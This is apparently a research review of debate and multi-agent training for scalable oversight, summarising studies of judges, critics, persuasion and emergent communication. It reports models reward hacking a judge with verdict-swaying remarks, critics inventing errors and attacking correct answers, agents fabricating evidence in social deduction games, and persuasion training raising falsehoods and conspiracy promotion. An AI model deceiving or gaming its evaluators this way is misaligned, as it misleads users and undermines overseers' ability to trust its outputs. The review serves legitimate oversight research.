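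In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had a model argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that each participant had named and was unsure about. Fact-checking rated about nine in ten of the theories false. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them.

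Arguments against the theories did produce large changes more often, moving 16 per cent of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent for arguments in favour. The scale may explain part of this, because people started at about 55 out of 100 on average and had more room to move down than up.

Truth had a clearer advantage when the researchers told the ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its average effect when promoting theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect when debunking them hardly changed. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory instead. In the rest, it kept nearly two-thirds of its earlier effect, mostly by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion. The advantage came from the instruction given to GPT-4o, since listeners hadn't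 become any better at spotting falsehoods.

People were more careful about what they would say in public. In another experiment with four newer models, debunking reduced the share of participants willing to post in favour of their theory by 24 points. Arguments for the theories raised that share by at most 9 points, even though three of the four models substantially increased private belief. Participants only wrote mock posts, but the result fits the idea that people demand better reasons when their reputation is at stake.

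The false beliefs were also easy to correct. After the version of GPT-4o without safeguards promoted a theory, another copy rebutted its false claims, and belief fell by 19 points, to below its starting level. This correction had advantages that a critic in debate training wouldn't have. The researchers told participants that the earlier model had misled them, and nobody defended the false claims.

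## Whether an opponent makes up for a weak judge

A judge who accepts many wrong answers may accept fewer if someone points out the mistakes, which is the critic's job in debate training. But the critic is rewarded whenever the judge rejects an answer, even a correct one, so it may also learn to mislead the judge into rejecting correct answers. Researchers first tested whether debates help judges, and later trained models on the judges' verdicts.

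### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

The early experiments made the judge weak by letting only the debaters read a long text. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a text to write convincing arguments for both the right answer and a wrong answer to a hard question about it. Reading the arguments didn't help judges choose between the answers. The group then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and judges still did no better than people who saw no arguments.

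Longer and more flexible debates worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single speaker argues to the judge with no opponent and has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates between people and 74 per cent after human consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' errors in the consultancies arose because the speaker obscured the relevant evidence.

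When AI models did the arguing, the figures for debate (78 per cent) and consultancy (80 per cent) did not differ clearly. The AI debaters quoted the story less than half as densely as human debaters did and often repeated the same quotations. The AI consultants were also much worse than people at defending wrong answers, so an opponent had less to expose.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stronger models and a tool that marked which quotations really came from the story. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate and 78 per cent with consultancy, while model judges were right 76 and 54 per cent of the time. Since each speaker had the right answer half the time, these figures imply that the model judges' discrimination was 52 points with debate and 8 points with consultancy, so having the right answer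 helped a speaker far more when there was an opponent.

Khan and colleagues also made the speakers more persuasive by generating several arguments at each turn and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to work. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. The researchers had to limit the length of the arguments because model judges tended to favour longer ones.

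Hiding the story favours debate, because the debaters can supply facts that the judge lacks. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, including mathematics and logic problems on which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but when no text was hidden, judges did little or no better with debate than when they answered alone.

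Consultancy is also a weak baseline when the consultant must often defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen. Kenton and colleagues therefore separately analyzed cases where the model argued for its own answer. Without an opponent, judges were about as likely to accept its wrong answers as its right ones, so training on those verdicts would hardly have rewarded accuracy. With an opponent, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers and slightly more of the right ones.

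### Training debaters on the verdicts

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model to win debates about stories hidden from the judge. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side and continued the debate from each. Training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in that side.

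Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the same model before training. Training a consultant made it more persuasive but didn't make judges more accurate. After training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story, while the consultants seem to have quoted less. The debaters that did best with the training judge also did best with a judge not used in training. This link was much weaker for the consultants.

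Irving and colleagues expected debate to work because each side would expose the other's mistakes. Arnesen and colleagues could check this by having consultants argue for both answers without seeing each other's speeches.

| What the judge saw | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately, with the scores combined | 72% |
| Two consultants, judged together | 75% |
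| Two debaters who could reply to each other | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point accuracy gap between consultancy and debate came from the judge hearing a case for each answer. The other two could come from the replies or from the debaters' different training. Judges were just as accurate in debates without replies, which suggests that the replies did little to improve accuracy.

The debaters in this experiment also couldn't choose which answer to defend, so training couldn't teach them to pick the right one.

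### Google DeepMind's proposer and critic

Two years after his study of nine tasks, Kenton and another team at Google DeepMind let the proposer find its own answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used mathematics problems similar to those in AIME, the American competition on which DeepSeek tested R1-Zero. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge provides the reward.)

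A single model, similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both proposer and critic, with different instructions for each. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

In each round, the proposer wrote a solution, the critic read it and wrote a short critique, and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. The judge did this eight times for each exchange. If it sided with the proposer six times, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The answer key didn't affect these rewards, so the researchers could use it to measure what the proposer was learning.

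| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Adding a critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the answer key. The absolute gain was small, and it comes from only three runs without a critic, four with one, and one with the answer key.

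The critic's larger benefit came after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to get wrong answers accepted. With a critic, accuracy levelled off. This matters because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so don't know when to stop training.

Slower learning may explain part of the difference. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of the training examples taught the proposer to solve problems. A proposer that learns more slowly should take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. But accuracy with a critic levelled off about 40 per cent of the way through training and held up afterwards, so slower learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

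Without a critic, the proposer also learned to add remarks designed to influence the verdict rather than support the mathematics. Nearly all of its solutions contained such remarks by 60 per cent of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer didn't learn to add these remarks, although it still skipped steps and occasionally claimed that a problem was faulty.

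Other ways of protecting the judge didn't work as well. When Kenton and colleagues had the judge choose the better of two solutions, the proposer exploited the judge even faster. Making the proposer write its solution in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell quickly.

### A weaker judge and misleading instructions

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. The proposer learned to exploit this judge sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer reply to the critic helped more, raising the proposer's accuracy nearly to the level it had reached with the normal judge and a critic. In preliminary experiments with the normal judge, the reply had made no difference.

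The arguments were still poor. Critics facing the weakened judge often made up faults, and proposers responded with emphatic language and accusations. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when the proposer could reply. A reply can apparently help a judge even if much of what both sides write is bluster, perhaps because it gives the judge a specific disagreement to check.

Training also overrode instructions to mislead. When the researchers told the proposer to give wrong final answers, it did so at first, and sometimes revealed the instruction. It then learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as it did without it. This happened with and without a critic, which suggests solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a deliberate mistake.

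In one version with the weakened judge, the researchers told the critic to mislead as well. The proposer improved about as much as before, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing them. Kenton and colleagues call these instructions a relatively mild test. They didn't try the method on a model that had learned to mislead through earlier training, which might be harder to correct.

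### Keeping the critic in check

All of these results depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words, with a penalty for writing more. In early experiments without a limit, the critic's arguments grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably teaches players to exploit the judge by default, unless developers restrict them.

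Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute the critic's advantage to speaking second. The critic can tailor its attack to a solution it has already read, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack. A word limit reduces this advantage, but it can also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake, which is the kind a judge may miss.

The critic was instructed to admit when a solution was right, and early in training it often did. By late in training it rarely did. Instead, it sometimes pointed to steps that the proposer really had skipped, which the judge found convincing, and sometimes quibbled over the wording of the problem. It behaved the same way under another version of the instructions, which told it to present the strongest case against the solution.

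The critic could have learned to be more accurate. In a separate experiment, the researchers stopped training the proposer and used the answer key to reward the critic. When they rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, it became reasonably good at doing so. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear reward, or too resistant to changing its verdict. Either way, a critic that can tell right solutions from wrong ones can still have trouble persuading a weak judge.

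### Why the two players learn different things

A similar study by Wells and colleagues, published on the forum LessWrong in 2026, had a less reassuring result. As Kenton and colleagues summarise it, the proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticism. The critic came to condemn right and wrong answers alike, and the judge rejected a growing share of the right ones.

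A proposer can learn mathematics from a judge who is getting worse, as long as the judge still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose the proposer is right 80 per cent of the time, and the judge at first accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. A more aggressive critic then lowers acceptance to 30 per cent for right answers and 10 per cent for wrong ones. The share of correct verdicts drops from 76 to 42 per cent, because the judge now rejects most of the right answers. But if each accepted answer gets one point, a right answer still gets 0.2 points more on average than a wrong one. RL compares several answers to the same problem, so it can still favour the right ones, though the signal is weaker. If the critic got every answer rejected, right and wrong answers would get the same reward and the proposer would learn nothing.

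The critic faces a different incentive. Its average reward is

accuracy × rejection rate for right answers + (1 − accuracy) × rejection rate for wrong answers

where accuracy is the proposer's. When the proposer is right three-quarters of the time, raising the rejection rate for right answers by one point earns the critic 0.75 points, while doing the same for wrong answers earns it only 0.25. It may be easier to get wrong answers rejected, since they contain real mistakes. But as the proposer improves, the critic has fewer mistakes to find and more to gain from attacking right answers. The same game can therefore reward truth in the proposer and rhetoric in the critic, and success at the first makes the second more profitable.

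Several differences between the studies could explain why the judge held up better at Google DeepMind. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model, Qwen3-30B, had largely mastered before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues had to weaken the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. An honest critic has little to criticize when the proposer is usually right. In the main comparison, Wells and colleagues also used a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. A judge as capable as the debaters also began to reject more right answers in their study, but more slowly.

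The order of turns differed too. In the longest version of Wells and colleagues' game, the critic attacked the answer, the proposer replied, and the critic spoke last. In Google DeepMind's longer version, the proposer spoke last. Unfounded criticism is more effective when nobody can answer it, so adding turns may help or harm the judge depending on who speaks last. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that turn order made no significant difference, but their debaters hadn't trained to take advantage of it. No experiment has yet changed only the turn order during training, and Wells and colleagues reported a single run of each version, so turn order is only a plausible explanation.

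How much the critic's behaviour matters depends on what developers want to keep. Brown-Cohen and Kenton would discard everything except the proposer's first answer once training ends. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie if it makes the proposer more accurate, although they also say that its cruder attempts to sway the judge don't inspire confidence. However, the same weights played both roles in their experiment, so the model that developers keep has also been trained to write the critic's arguments.

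### Whether the critic needs training

If training pushes critics towards rhetoric, developers might do better to leave the critic untrained. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) by selecting from many samples instead of changing a model's weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model judged the exchanges. The researchers could simulate a stronger proposer by picking the solutions that did best with the judge, and a stronger critic by picking the most damaging critiques.

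The experiment used 28 coding, visual puzzle and formal proof questions that Sonnet usually got wrong. With no critic, picking the judge's favourite solutions raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles but lowered it on the coding problems. Adding an ordinary critic generally improved accuracy, and picking the most damaging critiques made no clear further difference. Letting the proposer reply helped on coding and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs, where giving the proposer more room to think worked better than debate.

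One coding problem shows what a stronger critique can look like. A piece starts at the centre of a tree with several branches and moves at random until it has visited every point, and the program must calculate the average number of moves. The proposer's formula worked for the example in the question but was wrong in general. One critic tried the formula on a tree with two branches of one point each, where it gives 6, and mistakenly agreed with that result. The judge still gave the proposer a 59 per cent chance of being right. Another critic tried the same case and claimed that the answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

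The researchers describe the second critique as a successful counterexample. The critic was right that the formula failed, but its own figure was also wrong. The true answer is 5, because the piece takes one move to reach the first point, one to return to the centre, and three more on average to reach the other point. The judge evidently didn't notice the error and was persuaded by a specific number, whether or not the calculation behind it was sound.

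Arcadia Alignment calls its results on stronger critics inconclusive, because the estimates became noisier as the researchers selected more strictly. In a short follow-up, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while selecting the harshest one usually added little. So a developer with a fixed budget might do better to collect more critiques than to look for a harsher critic.

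In preliminary experiments at Google DeepMind, however, untrained critics did no better than no critic, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. The two findings may be compatible. Over thousands of updates, a proposer can learn what a fixed critic overlooks and use it on every problem, but picking the best of 20 solutions to one question gives it little chance to do so. An untrained critic might therefore be enough for choosing among a small number of solutions but not for a long training run.

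### Which judges a critic can help

A judge may also be too weak to benefit from a critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models without training any of them. The stronger model in each pair played both proposer and critic, and the critic could agree with the proposer. The gains in the table are in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

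| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the judge could solve alone | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Coding | 65.2% | 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Coding | 59.0% | No clear gain |
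| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Coding | 52.0% | No clear gain |

The judges that gained most from a critic could solve few of the puzzles themselves. This gives a critic an advantage over having the judge commit to its own answer first, which works only if the judge can solve the problem. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic lowered the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 points and hardly changed how often the judge rejected right answers, so discrimination rose by about the same amount.

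Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped a judge only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. When the judges that benefited reached a correct verdict, they had usually worked through the problem themselves. Having a critic made the gpt-oss judge less careful. It worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic but only 16 to 31 per cent with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

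The three pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so with only five pairs it is hard to separate the effect of these conditions from that of general ability. But the result suggests a quick test developers could run before using debate, measuring whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge does and whether the judge still checks answers after reading a critique.

A critic that passes this test before training might not stay useful once trained. In the pairs that benefited, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's, so the judge had in effect adopted most of the critic's opinion. This helped because the critic was free to agree and earned no reward for objecting. A critic rewarded for every rejection learns to stop agreeing, as Google DeepMind's did, and its objections are then much weaker evidence that the answer is wrong.

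In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, a single critique produced the whole gain and replies added nothing. This may also be because the critic was free to agree, and so perhaps made fewer unfounded attacks for the proposer to answer.

### A first test of the game with probabilities

In the prover-estimator game, the critic estimates the probability that each of the proposer's subclaims is true instead of just attacking them. Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train language models on this game in *When Debate Fails*, using questions about long passages. They trained the critic to bring its probabilities closer to the verdicts of a stronger model that checked the subclaims. They updated the critic five times for every update to the proposer, much as Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend.

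Neither player learned much. The critic's accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent with no clear upward trend, and the proposer barely changed from its starting model. Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't translate into behaviour that ordinary training can find, and they argue that the models' small size isn't the main reason.

Their evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. They mostly used a model with 1 billion weights, and the largest had 8 billion and trained for only 120 rounds. In the debate they reproduce, the proposer's subclaims had little to do with the original question, and the critic put nearly every probability close to 50 per cent. The theory assumes a proposer that can break its argument into relevant parts and a critic that can learn to judge them, and these models could do neither. According to the paper's summary, the players also settled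 on strategies that exploited the critic's weaknesses, but this is hard to reconcile with how little the proposer changed.

Guan and Hou list many of these limitations, along with noisy rewards and debates too short to contain the obfuscated arguments that the game is meant to defeat. They suggest training the critic on individual claims until its probabilities are reliable, before letting the proposer train against it.

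## What agents learn when no judge is appointed

When Jim tells Sally where he has found food, his gain depends on what she does next, and nobody scores his argument. AI agents can train under the same kind of pressure, with rewards that depend on how other agents act after hearing a message. What they learn depends largely on how closely the speaker's goals match the listener's, and on whether a misled listener ever finds out.

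### A shared payoff

Suppose a speaker can see which of two boxes holds a prize, a listener opens one box, and both earn a point if the prize is in it. A message the listener understands earns each of them 1 point, a meaningless one earns 0.5 on average, and a lie the listener believes earns nothing. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) notes more generally that cheap talk leaves agents free to lie, but that this causes no trouble in cooperative games, where communication can only raise their payoffs.

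The speaker is therefore under pressure to be accurate and to send messages the listener can use. But a usable message need not mean what it seems to mean. *Interpretable agent communication from scratch with a generic visual processor emerging* describes networks that learned a code for communicating about photographs and could then use it to communicate about blobs of random noise. The code evidently described low-level image features as well as objects.

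Two agents can use the same signal to mean opposite things without noticing. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which a sender sees the state of its environment and sends a signal, and a receiver responds with an action. The sender never sees the action and the receiver never sees the state, but both get the same reward. Agents play both roles and invent their own signals.

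Suppose the right response is to pull a lever when a light is red and push it when the light is green. Ann says "ba" when the light is red, and Ben has learned to pull when he hears it. Ben says "ba" when the light is green, and Ann has learned to push. They succeed every time. If Cleo joins them and hears "ba" from both, she can't respond correctly to both unless one of them changes their signal.

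All the populations that Kondylidis and colleagues trained learned to coordinate perfectly, but in some of them the agents relied on mismatched meanings like these and then failed with new partners. Shared meanings were certain to emerge only if a population had at least three agents and each interacted with all the others.

### Partly conflicting interests

Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, varied how closely the interests of a speaker and a listener aligned. Each has a target on a circle, and the two targets are a fixed angle apart. The listener picks a point after hearing from the speaker, and each does worse the further that point is from its own target. If the speaker reveals its target and the listener goes straight to its own, the speaker misses by the angle between them. An uninformed guess misses by 90 degrees on average. With targets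 30 degrees apart, the speaker therefore does much better by revealing its target than by saying nothing.

In the experiments, agents communicated in proportion to how far the two sides' interests agreed, and agents trained with standard methods learned to communicate even when they were partly in competition. Noukhovitch and colleagues also distinguish communication, which helps both sides, from manipulation, which helps one at the other's expense. The distinction matters because some researchers have rewarded agents for influence itself. The 2020 survey describes a reward that compares what other agents do with what they would have done had the speaker been silent, so a speaker can earn it as easily with a successful lie as with a useful warning.

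Agents with conflicting interests may also stop communicating. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), selfish agents failed to use free messages while bargaining, but agents that cared about their joint result succeeded. Noukhovitch and colleagues returned to this game and found that an agent that does better without communication learns to hide its proposal.

Competition does less harm when it is between teams. In *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020), two teams competed, but each speaker shared a goal with the listener on its own team. The competition made the teams more accurate and helped a language emerge faster.

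### Games with a hidden enemy

Social deduction games combine both situations, because players must share information with allies while an unknown enemy listens and joins in. Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model on a game based on *Among Us*. Four crewmates do tasks while one imposter tries to kill them. When a player finds a body, the group talks and then votes to eject a suspect.

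Winning is a poor training signal here, since a crewmate can vote correctly and still lose. Sarkar and colleagues therefore added two others. To train listening, they asked each crewmate after every message who the imposter was, and trained it towards the true answer. To train speaking, they rewarded a crewmate by how much its message raised the living crewmates' total belief in the true imposter's guilt. Suppose Green is the imposter, and three crewmates put the chance of this at 20, 30 and 40 per cent. If a message raises these to 50, 60 and 70, the speaker's reward is 0.9. A message that shifts suspicion from the imposter to an innocent player lowers the speaker's reward.

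Crewmates trained with both the listening and speaking signals won about twice as often as those trained with ordinary RL. Most of the improvement came from listening. Crewmates trained to listen already tended to share their suspicions, and the speaking reward added relatively little.

The speaking reward depends on whether the accusation is right, but not on whether the evidence for it is true. Crewmates learned to name suspects and describe where they had seen them, and they often made the evidence up. A crewmate who saw Green leave the room where the body was earns no more than one who invents the sighting, if both convince the others equally. The imposter trained on the reverse of the speaking reward, so it earned more by drawing suspicion away from itself. It learned to talk like the crewmates and accuse someone else, which sometimes worked because crewmates who hadn't seen the killing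 tended to back other players' claims. After crewmates and imposters had trained for several rounds against each other's earlier versions, crewmates still won slightly more than half of the games.

Some crewmates found a way to win without discussing anything. They all stayed silent, so only the imposter spoke, and then voted out whoever had spoken. Sarkar and colleagues stopped this by keeping one crewmate's weights fixed, so it couldn't learn the convention. A player who doesn't share a private convention, like Cleo, makes that convention much less useful.

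Zhang and colleagues, who reward social reading and social influence separately, found in 2026 that rewarding only wins gave unstable results across six games. In Werewolf, the average reward reached 0.88 during training but ended at 0.38. The Assassin in Avalon was an exception. Trained only on wins, it improved steadily while its messages shrank to brief agreement. Even if its side fails in its missions, the Assassin can still win by identifying Merlin, a player on the other side, and saying more hardly helped it do that.

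Rewarding models directly for reading other players worked more reliably. One model's accuracy at working out which side each Avalon player was on rose from about 55 to 78 per cent. To teach influence, Zhang and colleagues trained a player called the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and wants the werewolf to escape, so it has to mislead the others instead of working out who is guilty. The Minion picked an innocent player and earned reward when the others voted for that player. All five models improved, though some only slightly.

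Trying to influence others can also harm an honest team that doesn't know whom to accuse. Before any training, Zhang and colleagues gave the villagers different instructions. Qwen3-4B, a small model, won 21 per cent of games with no special instructions, 12 per cent when told to plan how to influence the others, and 34 per cent when also told to work out the hidden roles.

They then trained one model to play all the villagers, rewarding both skills. In nine-player games, its win rate rose from about 10 to more than 95 per cent. Against nine opponent models, most of them new to it, it won between 72 and 96 per cent of games, although its score for identifying roles was only 0.52 to 0.64 out of 1. The villagers were copies of one model with a common goal, so they were easier to persuade than sceptical strangers, and much of what they learned may have been how to coordinate their votes.

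### Competing for an audience

A seller and a customer have less in common than two villagers do. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with about 8 billion weights each to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority chose. In the version shown below, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

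Gains are in percentage points above 50 per cent, the win rate expected if the trained model were no better than the original. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for misrepresentation or disinformation. The summary of El and Zou's paper sometimes pairs a gain from one training run with a rise in falsehoods from another, so each row here covers one kind of training and one model.

| Task and model | Gain with the audience | False or misleading before | False or misleading after |
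|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Some increases were small; Llama produced only about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The audience's preferences carried over to real people, who chose the trained Llama model's pitch over the original's in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons.

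These results don't show that the false claims persuaded the audience. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so falsehoods may be a by-product of writing more vivid and specific messages. El and Zou's audience also had no way to reward accuracy. It saw only the two messages, without the product description or news story behind them, and neither writer could point out the other's mistakes, which debate training relies on opponents to do.

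The audience's other sources of information matter in economic models too. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) describes earlier work showing that media companies pander to what their audiences already believe, especially when those audiences have little access to other sources.

### Speaking and listening in turn

When RL scores each role separately, agents that take turns speaking and listening can still gain by lying, even though other agents' lies hurt them. Suppose that when a speaker lies to a trusting listener, the speaker gains 2 points and the listener loses 3. If every agent lies and spends half its time in each role, each loses half a point per round on average, so they would all be better off if they all stopped. But an agent that stops alone gives up the 2 points and still gets lied to. Adding the two players' rewards together would make lying unprofitable, because each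 lie would then lower their combined reward by 1 point.

Even agents that never lie can leave the hard work to each other. In *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, Handfield, García and colleagues (2025) model two debaters who want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds. Each starts with a random opinion on several propositions. They take turns making valid arguments, each of which rules out some combinations of opinions, and a debater whose combination is ruled out has to move to another. A debater's payoff is

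*w* × (number of true beliefs at the end) − (number of changes of mind)

where *w* is how much the debater cares about truth. Compare keeping two true beliefs out of three with reaching all three after three changes of mind. If *w* is 2.5, staying put earns 5 and changing earns 4.5. If *w* is 4.5, staying put earns 9 and changing earns 10.5.

Handfield and colleagues worked out which strategies are best responses to each other. When the debaters care little about truth, they refuse to debate, and on average half of their beliefs are true. When they care more, one may argue from things it believes to conclusions it rejects, which exposes contradictions in its own position. The other can then use arguments less likely to undermine its own beliefs and still benefit as false positions disappear. The pair would find more truths if both tested their own positions, but each prefers to leave that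 to the other.

In a narrow range of cases, caring more about truth makes the pair less accurate. No fixed pair of strategies is stable there, so each debater mixes strategies in proportions that leave the other with no better choice. The more one debater wants true beliefs, the more often the other chooses arguments that don't help it find them. If arguments can be invalid, refusing to debate becomes attractive in many more cases. These calculations are about idealised debaters who gain nothing by persuading anyone, but they suggest that penalising a model during training for changing its answer could discourage it from testing that answer.

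Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, in *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, tried to reward the arguments themselves. Their program, ArgRank, treats the statements in a debate as a network and scores each side using methods that measure each statement's "authority" within it. In such methods, support from a strong statement counts for more than support from a weak one. Bricman and colleagues then used self-play to train a language model, DebateGPT, to score well on ArgRank.

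This removes the pressure to please an audience, but it rewards a position whose statements support one another, and false statements can do that too. The program also has to recognise which statements support which, so a debater could gain by making a weak connection look strong. Bricman and colleagues say their tests uncovered "fundamental issues" as well as room for improvement.

### Reputation and later discovery

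If speakers meet the same listeners again, a lie can lose them future trust. Suppose an honest message earns a speaker 1 point, a lie that works earns 3, and each round has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. On average, four more rounds will follow. If the listener discovers a lie, she ignores the speaker from then on.

| Chance that the listener discovers a lie | Always honest | One lie, then honest |
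|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 points | 6 points |
| 50% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 90% | 5 points | 3.4 points |

Reputation favours honesty here only if listeners discover more than half of all lies. It also works better the longer the relationship is likely to last. If there were no further rounds, the speaker would always gain by lying.

A good reputation can also reward people for gathering information. Dessalles (2011), in *Providing information can be a stable non-cooperative evolutionary strategy*, asks why anyone would work to find things out and then give the knowledge away. In his model, speakers share news to show that they are good at getting it. This strategy can remain stable even when the search takes effort and the news is of no material use to listeners. But sharing news wouldn't demonstrate this skill if listeners couldn't tell real news from made-up news.

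No published experiment seems to train the same language models with and without a reputation to lose. To create this pressure, developers would have to let agents remember who misled them, and lower the reward for a message that later causes a loss of trust. If each training episode ended after one conversation, that loss would never affect the speaker's reward. A speaker with a reputation to lose might also switch to claims that nobody can check, such as vague predictions.

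Developers could instead delay the reward until the facts are known. Suppose a seller earns a point for each sale that isn't refunded, and falsely calling a watch case silicone raises the chance of a sale from 50 to 56 per cent. The false claim no longer raises the seller's expected score once about 11 per cent of buyers return the case. In El and Zou's experiment, nobody received the product, so nobody could return it.

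Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence about listeners. Each mission result in Avalon gives players more evidence about who is on which side. Over training, one model's accuracy at identifying sides rose from 58 to 71 per cent at the first mission and from 41 to 80 per cent at the third. Listeners can evidently learn to use facts as they come out. The experiment didn't test whether this makes speakers more honest.

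### Peer prediction

Some facts never come out, and then other agents' reports may be the only available check. Paying agents simply to agree doesn't work, because they can all say the same thing whatever the facts. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use a score that pays nothing for this kind of agreement. Several models mark another model's answers as right or wrong. For each pair of markers, the method counts how often they gave each combination of marks and calculates

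(both said right × both said wrong) − (only the first said right × only the second said right)

If two honest markers look at ten answers, five of them right, and make no mistakes, they score 5 × 5 − 0 × 0 = 25. If both call everything right, they score 10 × 0 − 0 × 0 = 0. A marker earns something only if their verdicts vary from answer to answer in a way that matches the other's. Both can see the quality of the answers, so they can match by judging it.

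The method does this for two separate batches and multiplies the results, so that the expected score is never negative. However, a marker that always reports the opposite of its judgment scores −25 in each batch, and the product is 625, the same as for an honest marker. Chen and colleagues assume that the markers start close to honest and stay there. Their method changes how the models' verdicts are used without changing the models' weights, and it improved accuracy on several benchmarks.

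Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used a related idea, called peer prediction, to train a model. A small model, the "expert", estimates how likely one participant's answer is, then reads a second participant's answer and estimates again. The second participant earns

log(probability after reading) − log(probability before)

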